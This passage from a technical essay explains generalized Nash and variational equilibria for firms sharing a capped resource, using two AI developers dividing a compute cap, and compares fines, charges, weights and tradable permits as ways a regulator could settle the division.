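- Each player's payoff is continuous, and quasi-concave in its own action. (Quasi-concavity is a weaker condition than concavity. It means that the actions giving a player at least some chosen payoff form a set without gaps.)
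- Whatever the others do, each player has at least one permitted action, and its permitted actions form a convex set that varies continuously with the others' choices.

Under these conditions a fixed-point theorem applies to the best responses. The awkward condition is that everyone must always have a permitted action. It holds for two developers who can each use between 0 and 100 units, because either can always choose zero. It fails for three, because two of them could take 100 units each and leave the third with no permitted amount, not even zero. Arrow and Debreu had a similar problem, because a household that owned shares in loss-making firms might have been unable to afford anything. They counted negative dividends as zero and then proved that this makes no difference in equilibrium.

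Rosen's theorem replaces that requirement with the assumption that the players share their constraints and that the permitted combinations of actions form a single closed, bounded and convex set (convex means that any blend of two permitted combinations is also permitted). Each player's payoff must be continuous, and concave in that player's own action. A cap on a total meets the condition on constraints for any number of firms, because the constraint is linear. A shared cap therefore has at least one equilibrium if developers' payoffs also meet the continuity and concavity conditions.

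Some limits would fall outside Rosen's theorem. A regulator might think the danger comes from two developers being large at the same time, and so limit the product of their amounts to 2,400. This would permit 100 and 24, or 24 and 100, but not the halfway point of 62 and 62, whose product is 3,844. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, prove that an equilibrium exists for many limits of this kind. Their proof requires only that each shared constraint be concave in each player's own action while the others' actions stay fixed, and that a player at the boundary always have some move that loosens every binding constraint. The permitted region may then curve inwards, or even consist of separate pieces.

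The usual proof has all players respond at once, which could take them outside such a region. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead have the players respond one after another. They also show that each connected piece of the region can shrink continuously to a point, so a more general fixed-point theorem applies.

All this depends on the firms sharing the constraint. Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example with no equilibrium, in which each of two players wants to make its own number as small as possible, but its rule requires the other player's number to be at least 0.5. A similar rule for AI would let a developer operate only if its rival spent enough on safety. Each firm's permission would depend only on its rival's spending, so both would cut their own spending to zero and neither would be allowed to operate. If the two requirements became a shared constraint, which neither firm may break by its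 own action, both would spend 0.5, and this would be an equilibrium. Braouezec and Kiani construct shared constraints from individual ones in this way, and connect them with binding agreements.

A small disagreement about the limit can also remove every equilibrium. In *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) study two players who divide a resource of size 1. Each needs a minimum amount and wants to leave some of the total unused. If they want to leave different amounts, no GNE exists, because the less cautious player always wants to expand past the point that the other accepts. This could matter for AI developers if they measured compute differently, so that one read a shared cap as 95 units and the other as 90.

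### Plans that exceed the cap

Existence theorems don't show how firms that choose at the same time could arrive at a permitted division. For this reason, Ichiishi called the model a "pseudo-game", "useful only as a mathematical tool to establish existence theorems". *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (2022) still uses the label, and keeps "game" for cases in which each player's options are fixed.

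Facchinei and Kanzow reply that some mechanism could keep the players within the constraint, but they do not specify which one, and different mechanisms can lead to different divisions of the cap.

The difficulty disappears if the firms move one after another. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) points out that when only the later player's options depend on the earlier player's choice, the pseudo-game becomes a true leader-follower game. But the order of moves then decides the division. If A chooses first, it takes all 100 units, whereas if B chooses first, it takes 50 and leaves 50 for A.

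Several rounds of provisional plans can fail to settle, though they might seem fairer. Facchinei and Kanzow describe two simple procedures for computing an equilibrium, one in which all players respond at once to the previous round's plans and one in which they take turns. Suppose that A and B start from zero and respond at once. They plan 100 and 50 units, which is 50 over the cap. A then cuts its plan to the 50 that B's plan leaves, and B cuts its plan to zero. In the next round both see spare room and go back to 100 and 50, and the cycle repeats for ever.

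A mediator, such as a regulator, could avoid the cycle by recommending an amount to each firm. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory of such recommendations to players with shared constraints. If the mediator recommended 70 units to A and 30 to B, each firm would do best to comply as long as the other did. The same holds for every other division in the range, so the mediator would in effect be choosing the division.

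Without a mediator, the regulator has to say what happens when claims exceed the cap. In Nash's demand game, which Reulke and colleagues discuss, players whose demands are incompatible get nothing. Applied to the two developers, this rule keeps every division from 50 to 100 as an equilibrium and adds one in which both claim all 100 units and get nothing. Neither can gain by changing its claim alone, because the only claim that would fit under the cap is zero.

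A milder approach is to fine developers for each unit over the cap. Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, work out when a large enough penalty turns a GNE problem into an ordinary Nash game whose solutions also solve the original. Suppose each developer loses the same number of payoff points for every unit by which the total exceeds 100.

| Fine per excess unit | Equilibrium total | A's equilibrium amount |
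|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 85 |
| 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 60 | 100 | 70 to 80 |
| 100 or more | 100 | 50 to 100 |

A fine of 30 is too small to hold the total to 100, while a fine of 100 or more holds it but allows the full range of divisions again. Fines in between rule out the divisions with the most uneven sacrifices. At 60 and 40, for example, A would gain about 80 points from another unit, so a fine of 60 wouldn't stop it from expanding. B, which faces the same fine and values its last units less, would then cut back. A regulator could use this to narrow its forecast, but only if it knew the payoffs well enough to avoid setting the fine too low and a point was worth the same to both firms.

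The regulator could also scale claims down in proportion until they fit under the cap. If the developers claimed what they wanted, 100 and 50 units, A would get about 67 and B about 33. But A can raise its share by claiming more, and faces no penalty for doing so. If the largest permitted claim were 1,000 units, A would claim all 1,000, and B, which wants half the cap, would match it. The claims would total twenty times the cap, and each developer would receive 50 units.

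## Variational equilibrium: the outcome with one common shadow price

A variational equilibrium (VE) is a GNE at which the same shadow price for the shared cap applies to every firm. Developers A and B have a range of equilibria under a cap of 100 but only one VE, which gives A 75 units and B 25. At that division, another unit would be worth 50 points to either developer.

Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods…*, count the VE among the most popular ways to choose one GNE from many. It appeals to a regulator because, in a case like this, it gives a single forecast for each cap. If the regulator's loss is the number of units the larger developer holds, the forecast under a cap of 100 would be 75, instead of anything from 50 to 100. But that forecast is useful only if firms tend to reach the VE, and the usual arguments for the VE give little reason to think they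 do.

### A test that covers joint moves

The test for a GNE compares a division only with those in a rectangle, where each firm chooses from its own options and takes the others' amounts as given. The test for a VE compares it with every division that the cap permits. Write X for that larger set:

X = {x : x_i ≥ 0 for every firm, and x_1 + … + x_n ≤ C}.

F(x) again lists the firms' marginal payoffs with their signs reversed. A division e is a VE if it is in X and

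F(e) · (y − e) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

Since X stays the same whatever e is, this is an ordinary variational inequality.

For the two developers, X is the whole triangle of permitted divisions. It contains 61 and 39, which A and B could reach from 60 and 40 only if both moved at once. F at 60 and 40 is (−80, −20), so the product for this move is −80 × 1 + (−20) × (−1) = −60. Because the product is negative, 60 and 40 is not a VE, although it is a GNE. At 75 and 25, F is (−50, −50), and the product for any y is −50 × (y_A + y_B − 100). Since y_A + y_B can't exceed 100, the product is never negative, so 75 and 25 is a VE.

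Every VE is a GNE, and Kim and Ferris (2018), in *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming*, give a short proof. If some firm could gain by changing its own amount while the others kept theirs, the new division would still respect the cap. It would therefore be in X, and the inequality would fail there. The converse is false, as 60 and 40 shows. Facchinei and Kanzow remark that "most" equilibria disappear when one keeps only the variational ones. (They also mention that many authors call the VE a "normalised equilibrium", which is confusing, because Rosen's original notion of that name is wider.)

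### Why the shadow prices are equal

Rearranging the inequality shows that y = e gives the smallest value of F(e) · y over the whole of X. Write m_i for firm i's marginal payoff at e. Since F has the signs reversed, e must then solve this problem:

maximise m_1y_1 + … + m_ny_n, subject to y being in X.

The marginal payoffs stay fixed at their values at e while y varies. This is one optimisation problem with one cap, so the cap has one multiplier, λ. The KKT conditions are

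- m_i = λ for every firm that has a positive amount,
- m_i ≤ λ for every firm that has nothing,
- λ ≥ 0, and λ × (C − e_1 − … − e_n) = 0.

Each firm's problem has the same conditions, with its own λ_i in place of λ. The single λ therefore serves as every firm's multiplier, as Nabetani and colleagues set out. Conversely, a GNE whose multipliers are all equal is a VE.

A small transfer shows the same thing. Moving a little of the resource from B to A changes the sum above by A's marginal payoff minus B's. If A's were higher, this transfer would violate the inequality, and if B's were higher, the opposite transfer would. The inequality therefore holds for both transfers only if the marginal payoffs are equal.

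In the two-developer example the equations are

2(100 − x_A) = 2(50 − x_B) and x_A + x_B = 100,

which give 75 units for A, 25 for B and a shadow price of 50. Each developer ends up 25 units short of what it wants. This equality is a feature of the example, in which both payoffs curve at the same rate, and a VE doesn't generally divide the sacrifice evenly.

In the example from Nabetani and colleagues, where two players share one unit of a resource, equal shadow prices require

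1 + x_2 − 2x_1 = 2 + ½x_1 − 2x_2.

With a total of 1, player 1 gets 4/11 and player 2 gets 7/11, at a shadow price of 10/11. In a GNE, player 1 can get anything from 0 to ⅔.

The VE also predicts how a tighter cap would change the industry. For caps between 50 and 150 units, A gets (C + 50)/2 and B gets (C − 50)/2, so each developer loses half a unit for every unit the regulator removes. At a cap of 50 or less, A gets everything, because its last unit is worth at least 100 points to A, while B's first unit is worth at most 100 to B. A regulator that believed this forecast would expect a strict cap to drive the smaller developer out. But at a cap of 50, giving all 50 units to B is also a GNE.

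### When a VE exists and when there is only one

For a VE to exist, it is enough that each firm's payoff is concave in its own amount and its marginal payoff varies continuously. This is because a variational inequality has a solution whenever F is continuous and X is closed, bounded and convex, and a cap on a total gives an X with all these properties. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) uses this result for firms that share one capped resource, and credits the proof to Rosen.

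There is only one VE if F is strictly monotone, which means that for any two different divisions x and y in X,

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) > 0.

If F is strictly monotone, there is at most one VE. Suppose two different points x and y were both VEs. Then F(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 and F(y) · (x − y) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

Rosen's condition for uniqueness, diagonal strict concavity, puts a positive weight r_i on each firm and requires that

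r_1(m_1(x) − m_1(y))(x_1 − y_1) + … + r_n(m_n(x) − m_n(y))(x_n − y_n) < 0

for any two different permitted divisions, where m_i(x) is firm i's marginal payoff at x. With equal weights, this is strict monotonicity again. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, extend the condition to decisions that are whole functions, such as a schedule over time, instead of single numbers.

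The condition requires diminishing returns and limited rivalry. Roughly, a firm's own use must lower its marginal payoff by more than its rivals' use changes it. For two developers with squared payoffs like those of A and B, the exact condition is that if each changes the amount it wants by some number of units for every unit its rival adds, the two numbers must average less than one. The version of B that wants 0.3 of a unit more for each unit A uses easily meets this condition, since A doesn't react to B and the average is 0.15. The VE then gives A about 78.3 units and B about 21.7.

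The condition can fail in a fierce arms race, and such races are one reason to want a cap. Suppose that each developer wants one and a half times what its rival has, less 10 units. Under a cap of 100, there are three VEs. Both developers could have 50 units, in which case each would want 65 and have a shadow price of 30. Both could have 20, which is exactly what each wants if the other has 20. Or both could stay at zero. A regulator that expected a VE would still not know whether the industry's total would be 0, 40 or 100.

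### The argument from a single price

The best-known economic argument for the VE concerns an administrator who charges for the resource. Kulkarni gives it in a form that one can break into steps:

1. An administrator can bring about any GNE by charging each firm its own shadow price for every unit it uses.
2. A GNE that is not a VE requires different prices for different firms.
3. To charge different prices, the administrator has to be able to tell the firms apart.
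4. If the firms are anonymous, it can't tell them apart.
5. So, if the firms are anonymous, the VE is the only GNE that makes sense.

The arithmetic for the first two steps is simple. At prices of 80 points a unit for A and 20 for B, A would want 60 units and B would want 40. At a single price of 50 points, A would want 75 and B would want 25.

The argument depends on there being a price. Buyers who face one posted price end up with equal marginal values, but a cap alone sets no price, so developers who share a cap can have different marginal values. In Kulkarni's own model, players divide a resource "without the intervention of an administrator" and pay nothing for it. Each player still has a shadow price, but nobody collects it, and nothing pushes one player's shadow price towards another's. *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2022) makes a similar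 jump when it traces the equal-multiplier condition to economic models in which the multipliers are shadow prices of resources "and are thus equal".

AI developers are also hardly anonymous. Becker expects California's SB 27 to cover five labs, and a regulator supervising so few would know each one's name and probably a good deal about its data centres. A rule of equal treatment would be a better reason for charging everyone the same price, but that would be a decision about how to run the cap. It wouldn't support using the VE to forecast what happens under a cap without charges.

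Kulkarni shows that if each firm's payoff depends only on its own share, the VE is the same as the competitive equilibrium, in which a seller offers C units at a price that clears the market and all buyers take that price as given. The VE is therefore a sensible forecast for such a market. The two developers' payoffs meet the condition, but it is doubtful that they would take the price as given, since a buyer with three-quarters of the market would notice that its own orders affect the price.

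### Stability and the guarantee of existence

There are several other arguments that the VE is better than the other equilibria. Facchinei and Kanzow call it "more socially stable", because it passes a test against joint moves as well as separate ones. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) makes the same point by saying that no collective deviation from a VE is collectively beneficial.

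"Collectively" here refers to the sum of the firms' gains and losses. If A and B moved from 60 and 40 to 61 and 39, A would gain 79 points and B would lose 21, so the sum would rise by 58. But B has no reason to agree unless A pays it, and at a GNE no firm can gain by moving alone. The extra stability therefore exists only if the firms can bargain and pay each other.

The same paper adds that a GNE that is not a VE may stop being an equilibrium after a small change in the constraint. Under a simple cap, however, a VE can too. If the regulator raised the cap from 100 to 101 units, A would want the extra unit whether the division was 75 and 25 or 60 and 40, so both divisions would stop being equilibria.

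Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, found conditions under which a VE exists whenever a GNE does. Game theorists call a smaller set of equilibria a refinement if it has a member whenever the full set does, so the VE is a refinement of the GNE under these conditions. Kulkarni and Shanbhag also showed that the conditions are necessary for certain games.

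Kulkarni and Shanbhag's proof uses the Brouwer degree, a whole number that counts the solutions of a system of equations, each as +1 or −1. The degree stays the same when the equations change slightly, and if it is not zero, the system has at least one solution. They describe the GNEs as the solutions of one system and the VEs as the solutions of another, and show that the two systems have the same degree.

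The theorem adds little for a cap on a total, because the permitted set is bounded and a VE exists anyway. It should matter more for shared constraints that leave the firms' amounts unbounded. It establishes that a VE exists but not that firms would reach it, since every division from 50 to 100 is also an equilibrium.

### Convenient to compute

The VE is probably popular mainly because it is convenient. Kulkarni (2011), in *Generalized Nash games with shared constraints*, calls GNEs "ill-posed and often intractable" and VEs "well-posed and surprisingly tractable". A modeller can find a VE by solving one variational inequality over a fixed set. Kim and Ferris explain that users of GAMS, a commercial modelling language, can write a shared constraint once and then set an option to compute either a GNE or a VE.

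The problem is even easier if the game has a potential function, a single function whose slopes match every firm's marginal payoff. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) shows that optimising this function over the permitted set gives a VE. For A and B, the sum of their payoffs is a potential function. The sum is −1,250 at 75 and 25, compared with −1,700 at 60 and 40 and −2,500 at 50 and 50. The example from Nabetani and colleagues has no potential function, because player 2's amount affects player 1's marginal cost twice as strongly as player 1's amount affects player 2's marginal cost. Many models of real markets have one. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games*, surveyed models in which several leading firms anticipate how a later market will respond, and found a potential function in every one.

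None of this makes the VE more likely to happen. Different algorithms for the VE would all return 75 and 25, however often a regulator ran them. Their agreement is not evidence that the firms will reach the VE, because the algorithms are designed to find equal shadow prices, while A and B each look only at their own payoff and at what the other leaves. Nabetani and colleagues point out that firms with different objectives will often have different multipliers, so a search for the VE may miss important equilibria. If the real outcome were 95 and 5, a regulator that had planned for the VE would face a leading developer with 20 more units than it expected.

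Ba and Pang say that a VE "does not always have a clear advantage" over other equilibria, and that a special focus on it is therefore hard to justify. They concede that the other equilibria are harder to compute and that theorists understand them less well. Their view seems right for a bare cap, but "not always" leaves room for cases where the VE does have an advantage, such as a cap with a uniform charge.

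### When every equilibrium is variational

In some games the VE doesn't narrow the forecast at all. Wadhwa and Dong study a market in which several companies buy data from the same sources. A source must make an effort to produce good data, and it takes part only if the total payment it expects from all the buyers covers that effort. Every buyer benefits from the data, since one company's use of a dataset doesn't stop another from using it. Each contract has a fixed payment and a payment that depends on the data.

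In any GNE, the payments to each source exactly cover its effort. If a source received more, any buyer with room to cut its fixed payment could do so without losing the source. This determines the total, but the buyers could split it in many ways. If a source needs $10 in fixed payments from two buyers, they could pay $5 each, or $9 and $1. In either case, neither could pay less without losing the data.

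The shadow prices don't help to choose between these splits, because if the source needed a dollar less, either buyer could save exactly one dollar, however much it was paying before. Wadhwa and Dong prove that if one GNE is variational, so is every other GNE whose contracts have the same data-dependent parts. They get a similar result for normalised equilibria with equal weights.

They attribute the failure to buyers being able to share data, and contrast data markets with markets for goods that only one buyer can use. But the same failure can occur with AI compute, even though a chip that is training A's model can't train B's at the same time. Suppose that A and B each earn one point for every unit of compute they use, with no limit on how much they want. Both then have a shadow price of 1 at every division of the cap, so every division from 0 to 100 is a VE.

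In the original example, the VE gives a single split because returns diminish. As A's amount rises, its shadow price falls and B's rises, so the two can be equal at only one split. Developers that sold access to similar models at the same steady profit per unit of compute would be closer to the flat case, and the VE would then be little help in predicting who gets the compute. A rule that made developers jointly pay for a shared testing laboratory would be even closer to the data market, because an extra dollar would cost each of them a dollar however they split the bill.

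### Doubling one developer's payoff

The VE depends on how one measures the firms' payoffs. Suppose that somebody doubles all of A's payoff numbers, so that u_A = −2(x_A − 100)². A still wants 100 units, and it still takes whatever B leaves up to that amount. Its best responses haven't changed, so the set of GNEs is the same as before, with A anywhere from 50 to 100. But equal shadow prices now require

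4(100 − x_A) = 2(50 − x_B),

which gives A about 83.3 units and B about 16.7. The VE has moved by more than 8 units although neither developer would behave differently in any situation.

Facchinei and Kanzow make this point by doubling B's payoff, which on the scale used here moves the VE to 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If A's payoff is multiplied by any positive number r, A's amount in the VE is (100r + 50)/(r + 1).

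| A's payoff multiplied by | A's amount in the VE | B's amount in the VE | Common shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| ½ | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 9 | 95 | 5 | 90 |

Every division strictly between 50 and 100 is the VE for some value of r, so the modeller must decide how a point of A's payoff compares with a point of B's before the concept gives a single answer. Bongarti and Hintermüller consider this useful. They call the weights a "multiplier bias" that selects one equilibrium from many, and note that it has no effect under private limits. Rosen's normalised equilibria explicitly allow for such weights. This flexibility is less useful for a forecaster, because the scale of a player's payoff is arbitrary in ordinary game theory, and the forecaster could never infer r from what A and B choose under the cap.

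### Does measuring payoffs in money help?

One could measure both payoffs in dollars of profit, so that the scale is no longer arbitrary. Doubling A's payoff would then mean that A earned twice as much from each additional unit of compute, and it seems reasonable for that to change the forecast. Kulkarni notes that if utilities are in money and the players can make any payments to one another, maximising their total utility is equivalent to ordinary economic efficiency.

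This answers the complaint about arbitrary units if the developers' goal is profit. Some may care more about reaching a certain capability before their rivals, which outsiders could not easily value in dollars. A dollar may also matter more to a developer that is short of cash than to one with a profitable search engine. One could measure all these motives by what each developer would pay for another unit, but that amount would depend partly on how much money the developer has.

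Measuring the shadow prices in dollars doesn't make them equal, however. If A can't pay B for a unit, 60 and 40 remains an equilibrium, even if everyone knows exactly how many dollars the unit is worth to each developer.

If the firms can trade, or the regulator charges them all the same price, even rough dollar estimates of their payoffs would be useful. Suppose the regulator knew B's payoff and the shape of A's, but its estimate of how much A earns could be too high or too low by a factor of two. Its forecast for A would then run from about 67 to 83 units, a range of about 17 units instead of 50.

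## Charges, tradable permits and quotas that settle the division

A regulator that can't predict how developers A and B will divide a cap of 100 units can instead try to settle the division by charging them for what they use, giving them tradable permits, or setting a fixed quota for each. Charges and permits work through money, so from here on we assume that one payoff point is worth the same number of dollars to both developers.

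### Weights that spread the burden

Rosen's normalised equilibria let the regulator describe the division it wants. It gives each firm a positive weight r_i, and a GNE is normalised for those weights if there is one number λ such that every firm's shadow price is

λ_i = λ/r_i.

A firm with a higher weight has a lower shadow price, so it ends up closer to the amount it wants. Krawczyk (2006), in *Numerical solutions to coupled-constraint (or generalised Nash) equilibrium problems*, describes this as a concession to the firm, and the full set of weights as the regulator's way of distributing the burden of meeting the limit.

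Equal weights give the VE, 75 units for A and 25 for B. If A's weight is 4 and B's is 1, A's shadow price must be a quarter of B's:

2(100 − x_A) = ¼ × 2(50 − x_B).

With a cap of 100, this gives A 90 units and B 10, at shadow prices of 20 and 80. A is 10 units short of what it wants and B is 40 short, so B bears four-fifths of the shortfall. If the regulator cut the cap to 95 and kept the same weights, A would give up one more unit and B four more.

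Rosen proved that concave games have a normalised equilibrium for every set of positive weights. A weight on A's payoff works like the multiplier that moved the variational equilibrium, so under a single cap, choosing the weights amounts to choosing how the firms divide it.

The division is harder to settle under several caps. If A were short mainly of compute and B mainly of electricity, A would need a higher weight under one cap and B under the other. Nabetani and colleagues construct a game with two shared limits and infinitely many equilibria, only one of which is normalised. A regulator could still reach the others by setting a separate charge for each firm under each limit.

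### Charges that replace the cap

Weights alone don't change what the developers do, but charges can. If A pays p_A for each unit it uses, and B pays p_B, their best amounts are

x_A = 100 − p_A/2 and x_B = 50 − p_B/2.

A charge of 50 points a unit on both developers gives 75 for A and 25 for B, as before, and charges of 20 for A and 80 for B give 90 and 10. Neither formula contains the other developer's amount, so each can decide separately and the total still comes to 100.

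Krawczyk proposes a charge on the excess alone, like the earlier fine for going over the cap but with a separate rate for each firm. Firm i pays λ/r_i for every unit of the excess, whichever firm caused it. At rates of 20 for A and 80 for B, A would stop expanding at 90 units and B at 10. Their total would exactly meet the cap of 100, so neither would pay anything. Both developers would prefer this charge to one of 50 on every unit, which would collect 3,750 points from A and 1,250 from B.

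It also has the advantage that the regulator needs to observe only the total. Krawczyk recommends it for cases where nobody can trace a violation to the offender. But it can punish the wrong firm. If A took 85 units while B kept to 25, the excess would be 10, and at a rate of 50 per unit, B would owe 500 points for A's decision.

### What the regulator has to know

To set a uniform charge, the regulator needs to find the price at which the developers together want 100 units, which it could do by trial and error. At a charge of 40 they want 110 units, so the charge is too low, and at 60 they want 90, so it is too high. *Nonlinear Effluent Charges* develops a procedure of this kind for pollution, in which the regulator keeps updating its estimate of how polluters respond and so needs less technical information from them.

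The difficulty is that a large developer would notice that its answers move the charge. Suppose that B answers honestly. For A to end up with x_A units, the charge must be high enough to make B content with the rest, which means 2(x_A − 50). A's payoff after paying is then

−(x_A − 100)² − 2(x_A − 50)x_A,

and this is highest when A asks for only 50 units and the charge falls to zero. A would end with −2,500 points, compared with −4,375 if it took 75 units and paid 50 for each. The trial would therefore finish at 50 and 50, and the regulator would conclude that the cap needed no charge at all.

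Unequal charges require more information. Any two rates that add up to 100 points bring the total to 100 units, so the regulator can't tell from the total whether the division is the intended one. It would have to measure each developer's use and adjust each rate separately.

Global Water Partnership's *Pollution charges* says that governments tend to set charges below the economic level because they do not know what it costs to reduce a particular kind of pollution. A low charge is still useful to a regulator that also keeps the cap in force, because it narrows the range of equilibria.

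| Charge per unit, on both | Units A wants | Units B wants | A's possible amounts under a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 to 100 |
| 20 | 90 | 40 | 60 to 90 |
| 40 | 80 | 30 | 70 to 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| 60 | 70 | 20 | 70, with 10 units unused |

At 40 points, a fifth below the right level, the range is 10 units wide instead of 50. Kulkarni shows that a GNE can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total payoff, even in games where every VE achieves all of it. He suggests a similar remedy for this waste, a reserve price, which can help by removing players with little interest in the resource.

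A charge on the excess leaves less room for error in setting the rate. Like the earlier fine, it fails to keep the total within the cap if it is too low, and again allows a range of divisions if it is too high. Krawczyk notes that a high enough rate always secures compliance, but a regulator that sets a high rate to be safe makes the division harder to predict.

### Different rates for different developers

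Whether a regulator may charge two competitors different rates depends on the jurisdiction. Courts in the United States generally allow tax rules to treat companies differently if there is a rational basis for doing so. In the European Union, a lower rate for selected companies can count as state aid, which is usually prohibited. A rate of 20 for the larger developer, A, and 80 for the smaller one, B, would be hard to defend politically in either place. It would also encourage evasion, since A could run B's work in its own data centres and charge B a rate between the two.

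The reverse case is easier, because one published schedule can produce it. Suppose the regulator wants 60 units for A and 40 for B, which requires rates of 80 and 20 points on their last units. The regulator could make the first 33⅓ units free for everyone and then raise the rate with each further unit, as in a progressive income tax, charging a developer that already has x units 3x − 100 points for the next one. A would stop at 60 units and B at 40, although both face the same schedule.

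A developer could reduce its bill by splitting into two companies, each with its own free units, so the regulator would have to count affiliates together. The regulator would still need to know both developers' payoffs to set the slope of the schedule correctly. But the schedule seems the most practical way to apply unequal weights, at least for a regulator that wants to favour smaller firms. To give A 90 units and B 10, it would have to offer a volume discount.

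### Three producers on a river

The standard worked example of these charges is the river-basin pollution game, which Haurie and Krawczyk introduced in 1997. Three producers along a river sell in one market, where each unit of output lowers the price by 0.01. Two stations measure the pollution that reaches them, and the limit at each is 100. Each unit of output adds 3.25 to the reading at the first station if it comes from producer 1, 1.25 if it comes from producer 2 and 4.125 if it comes from producer 3. Producer 3 pollutes the most per unit of output and starts from the highest unit cost.

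With no limit, pollution at the first station would be about 420. In *Coupled constraint Nash equilibria in environmental games* (2005), Krawczyk computes the equilibrium with equal weights, in which pollution is at the limit of 100 at the first station and about 81 at the second. Each producer's charge is then 0.574 for every unit by which pollution at the first station exceeds 100. He compares this equilibrium with the outputs that maximise the three producers' joint profit, and reports the weights that would make those outputs an equilibrium.

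| | Producer 1 | Producer 2 | Producer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with no limit | 55.3 | 14.9 | 53.7 |
| Profit with no limit | 61.3 | 13.3 | 57.6 |
| Output with equal weights | 21.1 | 16.0 | 2.7 |
| Profit with equal weights | 48.4 | 26.9 | 6.6 |
| Output at highest joint profit | 24.6 | 14.7 | 0.4 |
| Weight needed for that output | 1.001 | 0.778 | 0.918 |
| Charge rate at that output | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.592 |

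A rule that charges every producer the same rate can have very unequal effects. Under the limit with equal weights, producer 3 nearly shuts down and its profit falls by almost nine-tenths. Producer 2's profit doubles, because it pollutes little and its rivals' cuts raise the market price.

The last three rows show that unequal charges could raise joint profit from 81.94 to 82.21, or about 0.3%, but the regulator would have to charge producer 2 a rate 29% higher than producer 1's. Krawczyk thinks a regulator would prefer equal treatment, which seems right when the gain is so small. Joint profit is also a doubtful goal for a regulator, because it leaves out the effect on customers.

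Without the charges, the pollution limit would not lead to these outputs. Nabetani and colleagues divided the limits among the producers at random in the same game and found about 1,400 different equilibria. Berridge and Krawczyk, in *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria*, had trouble checking numerically that the charges work exactly, because the charge starts so abruptly at the limit, and relied on graphs of each producer's payoff. Krawczyk's later tests gave approximately the intended outputs. All these results assume that the regulator knows every producer's costs, the market's demand and how pollution travels down the river.

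### Permits that the developers can trade

With tradable permits, the regulator needs to know less. It issues 100 permits, one for each unit of compute, and lets the developers trade them. Suppose it gives 50 to each. B has all it wants, while A is 50 short and would gain about 100 points from one more unit. At a price of 50 points per permit, A wants to buy 25 and B wants to sell 25, so A ends up with 75 and B with 25, which is the VE.

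A pays B 1,250 points. A's payoff from compute rises from −2,500 to −625, so it gains 625 after paying. B's payoff from compute falls from 0 to −625, so it also gains 625 after being paid. If the two bargained over the whole block of permits instead of trading at one price, A would pay up to 75 points a permit and B would accept anything above 25. A would still end up with 75 permits and B with 25, because under any other division both could gain from further trade.

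If both firms take the permit price as given, the starting grant affects only who pays whom. If A had received all 100 permits, it would have sold 25 to B. A regulator can therefore use the grant to settle questions of fairness or win political support without changing the final division.

The advantage disappears if one developer can influence the price. Robert Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) showed this for a permit market with one dominant firm and many small ones. If developer A sets the price, as Hahn's dominant firm does, and B accepts it, A ends with 50 units plus a third of its starting grant.

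| Permits granted to A | A's final amount | B's final amount | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 75 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

A limits its purchases to keep the price down, or its sales to keep the price up. Only granting A exactly 75 permits leads to the VE, because A then has no reason to trade. To avoid the effects of market power, the regulator would need to know the right division in advance, and it would then have little need for a market.

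### Buying permits from a rival

So far A has wanted permits only for the compute. It may also gain when B has less, for example because B's customers come to A or because A is more likely to reach some capability first. Suppose that A gains 40 points for each unit by which B falls short of the 50 it wants:

u_A = −(x_A − 100)² + 40(50 − x_B).

The VE doesn't change. In a GNE each developer takes the other's amount as given, so A treats the new term as a constant and its marginal payoff is still 2(100 − x_A). The shadow prices are still equal at 75 and 25, and a fixed charge of 50 points a unit would still give that division.

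Trading permits leads to a different division. When A buys a permit from B, A gains one unit and B loses one, so the permit is worth 2(100 − x_A) + 40 to A. Setting this equal to B's value of 2(50 − x_B) gives 85 units for A and 15 for B, at a price of 70. If they start with 50 units each, both developers gain 1,225 points from the trade, so B has a reason to sell.

Permit trading differs from a GNE because a developer that buys a permit takes a unit from its rival, whereas in a GNE a developer considering one more unit assumes that its rival's use stays the same. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm buys up something its competitors need, partly to weaken them. If A gained 100 points or more for each unit B lacked, A would buy every permit.

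Nabetani and colleagues found a mild version of the same problem in a model of a two-firm electricity market. At the VE the first firm earned 1,969.5. At another equilibrium it earned 1,971.5 and the second firm earned the same, so the first could pay the second a little to move there. They conclude that the VE in this model is unstable and less likely to arise in reality.

Market power and foreclosure have opposite effects on A's share. If A set the price, started with 50 permits and also gained 40 points for each unit B lacked, it would end with about 73.3 units, which happens to be close to the VE. A regulator that saw permits settle near 75 and 25 therefore couldn't infer that the market was working as the simple theory describes. If A later lost its influence over the price, its share would jump.

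The regulator could stop A at 75 permits by limiting every developer to that number. This adds a private limit to the shared cap, and the regulator has to choose the size of the private limit. With five developers, foreclosure would probably be weaker, because a developer that paid to shrink one rival would also help the other three.

### Cap-and-trade for AI

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit system for AI companies that aims to cut energy use and help academics and smaller companies compete. It would cover only inference, because they fear that a cap on all compute would damage research. It would therefore not directly limit the training of more capable models.

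Each year, a governing body would give every large company free allowances:

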